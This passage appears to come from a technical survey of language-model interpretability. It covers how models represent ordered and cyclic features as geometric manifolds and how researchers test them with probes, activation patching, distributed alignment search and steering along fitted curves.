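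In cross-validation, however, the best shape usually did about as well as the next one to three. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times, which produced a statistically clear winner for every task except warm or cold months. But resampling adds no new prompts, so the ranking is reliable for these prompts and less certain for others. Clusters also could not have won for dates, because three dimensions have room for only four equidistant clusters. And the logarithmic line for durations may partly reflect the choice of durations, which were roughly logarithmically spaced.

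SMDS can only rank the shapes it is given. For cities, Tiblias and colleagues added a sphere, a cylinder, a flat map and distances along the Earth's surface to the candidates. The sphere scored best in all three models tested, with 2.29 on Llama against 2.12 for the runner-up.

### Manifolds hidden among other features

Centroids work well with seven days and thousands of sentences about each. With release dates of songs, there may be only a few examples for each date, and other features contribute most of each activation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, deals with this case. The method, called the Manifold Probe, assumes that

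x = φ(z) + η, with φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where η is everything else and is independent of z. Each function fₖ varies smoothly with the label, and uₖ is the direction that the model uses for it. For the circle of days, the two functions would be a sine and a cosine.

An ordinary linear probe predicts a function fixed in advance, such as the year itself. The Manifold Probe learns the function together with the direction w that predicts it, by minimising

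Σ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. After the most predictable function, the probe finds the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression, of x on each fₖ(z), gives uₖ. The directions w and u can differ because w also has to avoid interference from other features. Every step requires labels, but the shape doesn't have to be specified in advance.

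Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, half for training and half for testing. The most predictable function was close to the year itself. The first five functions, rotated to make them easier to interpret, separated the decades, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out single states, which a probe for latitude and longitude alone would have missed.

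The independence assumption can fail in a dataset like this. If the works from the 1950s were mostly films and the later ones mostly songs, the estimated curve would include the difference between films and songs. The method also needs many examples relative to the number of dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. With fewer examples, Modell suggests first reducing the dimension of the activations with PCA.

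### The night sky

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) describe a feature with a two-dimensional surface. They gave seven open models 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", for each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then fitted a linear map from the first eight principal components to positions on the celestial sphere, leaving out one object at a time and using the map to predict its position.

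In six of the seven models, the prediction explained up to 65–85% of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at the best layers, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. With only eight components and 188 objects, there is little room for overfitting. A flat star chart would have a coordinate that jumps from 360 degrees to 0, but these components showed no trace of such a jump.

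The sphere appears clearly only when the prompt is about proximity in the sky. With prompts such as "X was first observed by", the first eight components contain almost none of it. When asked directly, models that could reason before answering located most of the stars and other objects to within 1 degree, so they must have more accurate information somewhere else. It is unclear what the sphere is for.

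Storan and colleagues reanalysed these activations and found structure beyond a round sphere in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mainly contain the three coordinates of the sphere, and the next four contain functions that vary twice as fast across it, which correspond to the second pair of waves in the weekday example. The surface still has the topology of a sphere but bends through more than three dimensions.

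They also looked for the sphere in text. Positions estimated from co-occurrences in four astronomy guides had an average cosine of 0.55 with the objects' true positions, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had chosen these four from 24 books because co-occurrence in them correlated with closeness in the sky, so the selection guaranteed some agreement. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large, that correlation was almost zero. If the sphere comes from text statistics, they are probably those of specialised text.

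### Bracket depth, indentation and the size of numbers

Earlier work had found that a model represents the number of characters in a line of text as a point on a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used centroids and PCA to look for similar curves for other ordered variables in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

| Variable | Components for 90% of the variance | Best probe score on test data |
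|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth of brackets | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

The result for columns is convincing, but the result for brackets is not. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for depth 0 is separate from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction. If ten of the eleven centroids coincided, a single component would explain all the variance without ordering those ten by depth. The probe also overfit heavily, with at least 99% accuracy on training data but only 53–57% on test data. These models may represent little more than whether a token is inside brackets.

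Numbers gave the least orderly result. Among the 20 SAE latents that varied most with magnitude, up to 12 responded selectively to certain magnitudes, but none rose or fell steadily at any layer tested. The latents' responses were also erratic, and the centroids showed no clear order in the PCA plots. These are stronger evidence of disorder than the lack of steady trends, which is compatible with tiling because a latent for thousands should peak in the middle of the range. The probe still predicted magnitude fairly well, so the representations do contain the information. One possible reason for the disorder is that numbers of the same size occur in prices, dates and scores, which the model may represent differently. The prompts may also help explain the contrast with durations, whose logarithmic line came from prompts that required comparing them.

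### False shapes

PCA turns almost any gradual change into a curve. If a sequence has positions t from −1 to 1 and similarity falls slowly with distance, the first two components are close to sin(πt/2) and −cos(πt), apart from their scale. If the first is x, the second is 2x² − 1, so the points lie on a parabola. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts such arcs for every evenly spaced sequence of this kind, and plots of later components show Lissajous curves, the paths traced by combining two oscillations at right angles. The arc is real, but it reveals little more than that neighbouring values have similar activations. An activation that drifts gradually over a text would also produce one.

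Template prompts in which little except the day varies also create false confidence, because the day then dominates the principal components. Tiblias and colleagues measured the average similarity between pairs of prompts with BERTScore, which is 1 for identical texts. Their own prompts scored 0.80 to 0.85, while the weekday and month prompts of Engels and colleagues scored 0.96. Engels and colleagues also found circles with SAEs trained on general text, so their conclusion does not depend on those prompts alone.

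Averaging can make a weak pattern look clean. Suppose the days form a circle of radius 0.05, while individual activations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 activations per day, the error in each centroid is about 0.01, so a plot of the centroids would show a neat circle. It would still be almost impossible to tell the days apart from individual activations. Bassi and Tomar point out that the activations for one value may also form separate groups, so their centroid can lie where there are no activations.

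Finally, a feature can have too few values to distinguish between shapes. Three evenly spaced points on a circle are also three equidistant clusters. With two values, every shape that separates them is the same, which is why six of the seven shapes tie in the last column of the SMDS table. The seventh, the circle, scores 0 because its formula treats the labels 0 and 1 as the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for features with two values.

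### Controls

Leaving out a value altogether is a stronger test than leaving out some prompts. A map fitted to other sentences about Thursday may place Thursday correctly without capturing the shape. Instead, one can fit the circle to six days and check whether activations for the seventh fall in the gap. The sky experiment did this with stars and constellations.

**Shuffled labels.** Assigning the labels at random shows how good a fit the method produces by chance. For dates, this lowered the circle's SMDS score from 1.93 to 1.00 in Llama and from 2.93 to 0.86 in Qwen. So a score near 1 is not evidence of a circle, even if the circle scores higher than other shapes. For times of day, the circle ranked first in Llama with a score of only 1.21. Storan and colleagues used the same control for months, and their predicted positions matched word embeddings with a cosine of 0.96, compared with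 0.35 for shuffled months.

A projection fitted to template prompts should also put the values in order in ordinary sentences, where many other things vary. Plotting individual activations along with the centroids helps to check this, as does reporting how often the point on the curve nearest each activation has the correct value. If the order disappears, the shape may exist only in a particular context, as the sphere of stars seems to.

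## Testing a subspace by patching it

A feature can have a clear shape in a subspace that the model never uses. The usual way to test whether the model uses a subspace is to patch it, h′ = h + P(h_other − h), where P projects onto the subspace and h_other is the activation from another input. This replaces only the part of h that lies in the subspace. The strength of the evidence from a successful patch depends on which inputs are chosen and what the patch is compared with.

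### Designing the test

The two inputs should differ in only one variable. For the circle of days, they could be "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is", whose answers are Wednesday and Sunday. If the durations also differed, a change in the answer could come from either variable.

The usual measure is a difference in logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit for Wednesday minus the logit for Sunday is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This difference should be positive before the patch and negative after a successful one. One can also count how often the model's top answer switches, but this misses smaller shifts.

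Different patches at the day's token test different properties:

| Property | What to patch into the Monday prompt | Result if the plane of days has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the plane, from "Two days from Friday is" | The answer becomes Sunday |
| Necessity | Everything except the plane, from the same prompt | The answer stays Wednesday |
| Selectivity | Only the plane, from "Three days from Monday is" | The answer stays Wednesday |

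If the activation also encodes the day outside the plane, the plane can fail the test of necessity even though the model uses it. Another way to test necessity is to remove the subspace's contribution. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed one SASA block's subspace, the probability of month names fell by about half. Removing other blocks' subspaces had almost no effect, which is also evidence of selectivity.

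Patching the full activation shows how large an effect to expect. If it changes the logit difference by 6 and patching the plane changes it by 3, the plane accounts for half of the effect. If patching the plane has an effect but patching the full activation has none, the plane patch is probably doing something that the model does not normally do.

A random subspace is a useful control only if it is well matched to the subspace being tested. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of the squared difference between two activations. For a plane in Mistral 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.05%, so patching a random plane will almost never have an effect. A fairer control has the same number of dimensions and the same variance as the tested subspace, such as a random plane chosen from among the directions in which activations vary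 most.

Huang and Hahn patch subspaces instead of single SAE latents because replacing one value with another can require changing several latents. Suppose one latent represents "the previous token is John" and another represents "the previous token is Mary". If we copy only the Mary latent from an input with Mary into an input with John, the resulting activation represents both names. Copying only the John latent removes John without adding Mary. Patching a subspace that represents all the names replaces John with Mary in a single step.

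### Weekday and month arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested circles of days and months with prompts like the ones above. They used 49 weekday prompts (seven starting days times seven durations) and 144 month prompts (twelve months times twelve durations).

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

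GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues patched the two larger models, using a custom method:

1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to their first five principal components, Wx.
2. Fit a linear map P from these five coordinates to a circle of radius 1, with each day at its calendar angle.
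3. Pick a different day and calculate its ideal point c on the circle.
4. Replace the activation with x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄), where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point on the circle back into five coordinates.

The new activation contains nothing from the second prompt except the identity of its day. Everything outside the circular subspace takes its average value, so no other copy of the day at that token can affect the result. This makes the patch a demanding test of whether the subspace is sufficient. It also gives some evidence of selectivity, because the model must still combine the new day with the original duration, which it can read from an earlier token.

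Trying every other day or month for each prompt gave 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches per layer. One baseline replaced the whole activation with the one from the other prompt, another replaced only its first five principal components, and a third replaced the whole activation with the average. In early layers of both models, patching the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than replacing the five components. The circle lies within those five components, so its advantage over them probably comes from replacing the rest of the activation with its average, which the five-component patch left unchanged. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token.

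The circle in these tests came from labelled prompts. Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found in layer 8 of Mistral by clustering SAE latents, using labels only to place the days within it. The average logit difference between the original answer and the new one was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted directly to layer 8. These are odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. When they applied both layer 8 circles to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the directly fitted circle gave 0.029, which is no effect. The plane found without supervision therefore seems closer to something the model keeps from layer to layer.

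They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, using radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the angle represents the day.

The experiments are good evidence that the circle is sufficient for these prompts, but they do not show that it is necessary. They did not include random planes of equal variance or patch everything except the circle.

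### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the supervised counterpart of the methods that find subspaces without labels. It searches for the subspace whose patching has a specified effect on the output. One begins with an algorithm that the model might be following. For weekday arithmetic, it could have two variables, the starting day and the duration, and add them to get the answer. One then sets aside k coordinates for the starting day and learns a rotation R of the activations:

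h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + D R h_other],

where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the k coordinates and zeros elsewhere. This is ordinary subspace patching with P = RᵀDR.

The algorithm provides the training labels. If the current prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the other is "Three days from Friday is", replacing Monday with Friday as the starting day should change the answer to Sunday. Training adjusts R by gradient descent to make that answer more probable, without changing the model's weights. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind DAS, in which an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on the matching parts of the network.

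Researchers can use supervision to find a very small subspace for a variable they care about. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They looked for a single direction that represents whether the repeated name came first or second. Patching this direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched the model's answer in 74.8% of cases, while patching the entire residual stream at the same token switched it in 54.8%.

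*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to find where this information enters the stream. Accuracy was 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the output of the layer. No single head in the layer scored above zero, so several heads seem to write the information together.

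The main risk is that DAS optimises the same effect that researchers then cite as evidence. It can also overfit. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a problem when the training data contained only a few names, so their main tests used different names, objects, places and sentence templates. DAS can find only the variables that someone thought to include in the algorithm.

### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

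Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change the output in the expected way even when the model does not use the subspace. Consider activations with two coordinates. The first is 1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 for every real input, but later layers would respond if it changed. The two inputs therefore give the activations

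h = (−1, 0) and h_other = (1, 0).

Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which does nothing because no later layer reads that coordinate. Patching the second does nothing either, because it is 0 in both activations. But if we patch along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), the components along v are −0.71 and 0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times v:

h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. Patching in the opposite direction gives (0, −1), so the output changes the right way for each name order. Patching along the diagonal turns a difference between the inputs in a disconnected direction into a change along a dormant one. For a patch along a line at angle θ to the first axis, the second coordinate becomes sin 2θ, which is greatest at 45 degrees. An optimiser that searches for the largest change in the output will therefore find the diagonal.

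Makelov and colleagues expect this problem to be common inside multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token separately between attention steps. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden values but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the directions in its hidden space are disconnected. They used DAS to find a direction inside the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and compared it with the direction in the residual stream:

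| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so for the last row they removed the part of the residual direction that the three most important attention heads for the task do not read. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the residual direction loses almost none. Patching subspaces with 100 dimensions produced the same problem. They even found an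 MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The two-dimensional example can also be interpreted as a model with two working subspaces whose effects always cancel, since patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), changes the second coordinate by −1. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. The result with random weights supports their view, since it suggests that such directions exist whether or not the MLP has learned anything.

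### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, but when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), the patch kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject this direction.

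That figure comes from leaving the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at less than unit length. Scaling it to length 1, as the projection formula requires, restores the full effect, so the direction passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also passes, because its remainder points along (0, 2, 1) too. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so the example is too simple to show that the test can tell real directions from illusory ones.

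Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements is stronger. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but switched only 4.2% of answers, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also reduce the logit difference by about 50%, without changing any behaviour. But the average logit difference in this task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so the reduction Makelov and colleagues measured is much larger than in this example. Makelov and colleagues also argue that a circuit may spread a signal over several components, in which case a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely switches the answer.

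The two groups also disagree about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues learned one direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that training and testing on the same pair risks overfitting, and that this tests only one algorithm, "return the other prompt's answer".

The two groups agree more in practice than their wording suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found a much stronger effect in the residual stream than in the MLP. Patching a direction switched 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, through which all information at a token must pass, and testing which components write to and read from the direction. Their residual direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the relevant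 attention heads were most sensitive.

### Subspaces found without optimising for the output

Huang and Hahn argue that subspaces found by neighbor distance minimization (NDM) largely avoid this problem, because the method searches for independent subspaces rather than for effects on the output. In the two-dimensional example, h has components (−0.71, −0.71) along the two diagonals, and h_other has (0.71, 0.71). Each component determines the other, so if the two inputs are equally common, the components have 1 bit of mutual information. The original coordinates have none, so a method that searches for independent subspaces would select them. A larger block containing both coordinates would also avoid the problem, because patching it would replace (−1, 0) with (1, 0), an activation the model actually produces.

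The circles that Engels and colleagues found are protected in a similar way. A direction in which activations never vary is perpendicular to every principal component with nonzero variance, so the first five components cannot include it. Both groups also patched the residual stream.

These protections are only partial, because NDM's subspaces are not perfectly independent and a direction that varies slightly on real inputs can still act as a nearly dormant pathway. Selecting subspaces by the size of their patching effect also reintroduces some optimisation. Choosing the best of a dozen fixed blocks leaves much less room for error than a gradient search over all directions in a 768-dimensional space, but one should still confirm the choice on new inputs.

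### Nonlinear maps that can fit anything

DAS rotates activations, so it can find only flat subspaces. A more flexible map could in principle locate a variable on a curved surface. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without limits on this flexibility, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves the same task. Their theorem assumes that:

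- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, which is true of text;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- some activation at each layer can produce every possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the correct answers when no one intervenes.

Each activation identifies the input that produced it. An unrestricted map can therefore recover that input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and return a new activation that makes the network give the same answer. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so a match between the network's output and the algorithm's is no evidence of how the network works.

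In experiments, flexible maps achieved high interchange accuracy even for networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues applied DAS to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, replacing the rotation with an invertible neural network. On a task much like the one about Mary and John, interchange accuracy was 100% in models with random weights. On another task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, it was more than 80% in a small network with random weights.

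Sutter and colleagues report two findings that make the problem less severe. The nonlinear map scored poorly on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Linear maps also followed the 410-million-parameter model's actual performance during training more closely than nonlinear maps did, approaching perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps in this case but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

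The theorem is about maps fitted to produce the right output, so it matters for anyone who trains a curved map to improve patching scores. Two simple controls are to repeat the procedure on a model with random weights and to test it on names or values absent from training. The theorem does not apply to planes found by NDM or SAEs, or to a plane fixed in advance.

### Activations the model never produces

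The point (0, 1) in the dormant-pathway example is unlike any activation that the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is a general problem with patching. They prove it for a disc of radius r. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. The same happens for some pair of points on almost any shape, except a rectangular box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

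For the idealised days of the week, Monday is (1, 0) and Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97). Patching only the first coordinate from Monday into Wednesday gives (1, 0.97), which is 1.39 from the origin and close to Tuesday's angle. Patching both coordinates gives Monday exactly. A subspace should therefore contain the whole feature. Even then, the patched activation may be unnatural if the feature and the rest of the activation depend on each other, for example if patching introduces "Tuesday" into a sentence about church services.

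Grant and colleagues measured this divergence for three common methods: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace. In each case, the changed activations were further from natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the unnatural part lies in directions that later layers ignore, it cannot affect the output. It does harm when it activates a dormant pathway, which is one that the model does not normally use. That pathway may produce the answer the researcher expected, or it may change some other behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

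Engels and colleagues' patches also create unnatural activations, since they combine an ideal point on a circle with the average of everything else. The experiment with different radii is reassuring because the answers still followed the angle when the activation was well off the circle. More generally, one can check whether patched activations are farther from their nearest natural neighbours than natural activations usually are. Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate.

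### Editing a continuous variable

Swapping activations between two inputs works well for a variable with a few distinct values. For a graded variable, one may want to set an exact value that no available input has. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, do this with a regression. They reduce the vectors to their principal components, scale each component to have mean 0 and variance 1, and predict the variable from the resulting coordinates z:

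ŷ = β₀ + β·z.

To change the prediction to a target value y*, the smallest possible edit is

Δz = (y* − ŷ)β / ‖β‖².

If β = (1, 2), the current prediction is 1 and the target is 6, then Δz = 5 × (1, 2)/5 = (1, 2). This raises the prediction by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as required. They then reverse the scaling and the reduction to get a vector they can put back into the model. For a variable between 0 and 1, they use a form of regression that keeps predictions in that range.

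Their example is verb bias, which is how much a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". Language models, like people, tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just seen, and the verb's bias affects how strong this tendency is. Zhou and colleagues collected 2,200 steering vectors from Llama-2-13B. Each vector was an average of activations from texts that repeated one of 22 verbs in one of the two structures. They edited the bias in these vectors, added the edited vectors to activations for new sentences and measured which structure the model preferred.

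With the original vectors, verbs that favoured "gave a book to her" pushed the model further towards that structure. This relationship reversed when the experimenters changed each bias b to 1 − b, and the differences between verbs almost disappeared when they gave every verb the same extreme bias. The reversal is more convincing because an edit that only damaged the vectors could have removed the relationship but would be unlikely to reverse it.

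The method needs labels and changes the variable along a single direction, but a cyclic variable such as the day would require editing at least two coordinates together. Zhou and colleagues also found that the steering vectors contained information about how unexpected each verb's structure had been, but the model did not use this information when choosing a structure for the new sentences.

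## Steering along a manifold

Patching the plane of days shows that the plane encodes the day of the week, but not whether the curve through the days matters. To test this, researchers move an activation from one value to another in small steps, once along the fitted manifold and once along the straight line between the same endpoints. If the curve matters, the model's outputs should differ between the two paths.

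### A short cut across the circle

On the idealised circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), 154 degrees further round. The two routes compare as follows:

| Share of the route | Along the circle | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0°, radius 1 | 0°, radius 1 |
| 25% | 39°, radius 1 | 12°, radius 0.54 |
| 50% | 77°, radius 1 | 77°, radius 0.22 |
| 75% | 116°, radius 1 | 143°, radius 0.54 |
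| 100% | 154°, radius 1 | 154°, radius 1 |

The midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the origin, far from any natural activation. The angle also changes unevenly along this line. Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days by angle for 67% of the route along the circle but only 29% of the straight line, so the output of a model that uses the angle would seem to jump from Monday to Thursday.

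The small radius also makes the output less certain. Suppose the model's logit for each day is 5 times the activation's component in that day's direction. Halfway along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday each get a probability of 48%. Halfway along the straight line, they get 29% each, and the other five days share the rest. In a real model, words that are not days could become more likely than the days.

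### Activation and behaviour manifolds

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They prompted the model to do arithmetic with weekdays, months, letters and ages, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

They took the activation at the last token of layer 28, reduced it to 64 principal components and averaged it over all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave one centroid per answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the centroid for Wednesday. The activation manifold is a spline through these centroids. They ordered the centroids by label for letters and ages, and by angle in the first two principal components for weekdays and months.

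The behaviour manifold is a similar curve through the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. Taking the square root of each probability puts the list on a sphere of radius 1, where the distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The average outputs for the seven days form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to the right answer and much of the rest to neighbouring days.

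Wurgaft and colleagues then measured how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the behaviour manifold:

| Concept | Distance along the activation manifold | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look. If the steps between neighbouring values are fairly even, any two curves that pass through the values in the same order will have closely correlated distances, even if that order is random. Layer 28 is also only about three layers from the end of the model, where one would expect activations to resemble outputs. Steering is a better test because it involves changing the activation and measuring the effect.

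### Steering by both routes

For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, the two routes are

- straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- manifold: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the spline, and s turns a position into an activation. Wurgaft and colleagues inserted 50 points from each route into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. They tested up to 50 pairs per task.

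Steering along the manifold moved probability steadily from each value to the next, whereas steering along the straight line made it jump between values that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept.

To measure how natural a route's outputs are, they used the Bhattacharyya distance to the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold:

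−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ).

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap, which is 1 if p and q are identical. If p is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and q is certain of Monday, the overlap is 0.71 and the distance is 0.35. Adding up the distances at all 50 points gives the route's energy, with lower values meaning more natural outputs. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap, which is easier to interpret:

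| Concept | Energy, manifold | Energy, straight | Overlap, manifold | Overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

The straight line has about 2.8 times as much energy on average, and the difference is statistically clear for every concept. For weekdays and months, though, both routes stay close to natural outputs most of the way. The difference is much larger for ages, where even the manifold route is some distance from natural outputs.

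The comparison may be flawed because manifold steering changes only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation. This difference probably does not explain why straight-line steering does worse. The weekday task has 49 prompts and the letter task 48, and 49 activations can differ from their average in at most 48 directions, so 64 components are enough to hold all the variation. Straight-line steering does about as badly on these two tasks as on months and ages, which have 84 and 909 prompts.

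### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 outputs along the behaviour manifold and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and could adjust only the first 32 principal components. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation manifold:

| Concept | R² of the optimised path | R² of the straight line |
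|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is good evidence for weekdays, because the search could have produced the same outputs in many other ways. It had 32 coordinates at each point, while eight probabilities that sum to 1 have only seven degrees of freedom. But R² counts only the directions in which the manifold route extends, so the optimised path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty that kept activations near their usual length.

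### Surfaces

The same approach works on surfaces. In one task, the experimenters assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The model has to learn the layout from the prompt. Steering along the fitted surface moved the model's predictions across the grid in order while barely changing the row, or up and down while barely changing the column. Steering along straight lines again made the predictions jump. The nouns are not arranged this way in ordinary text, so the surface cannot simply come from word statistics in the training data.

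A second dimension can also represent uncertainty. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B answered weekday sums with up to 20 days to add, and the centroids were grouped by the number of days added. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles made a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for the three groups with smaller numbers kept the days in order, and the answers were less certain for larger numbers.

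### Steering an inferred mean

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered something the model has to estimate. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The model has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two match closely.

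Varying the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100 traces a curve in activation space, and varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 traces another. Steering halfway from 300 to 700 should produce a mean of 500 and leave the standard deviation at 100. Steering along a straight line gave the right mean but a much wider distribution. Steering along a spline through the centroids kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

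Steering along a straight line would also work in an ideal model. The last layer's activation determines the logits linearly apart from a normalisation step, so averaging two activations roughly averages their logits. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and standard deviation 100 gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The widening must therefore come from this model's departures from the ideal, perhaps in its logits for numbers far from the mean.

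Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise each mean. At the last layer the probes were 99% accurate, but pushing activations along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again widened the distribution. Interpolating smoothly between probes for neighbouring means held the width steady only from about 300 to 500. A direction that detects a feature accurately may therefore not be a good one for changing it.

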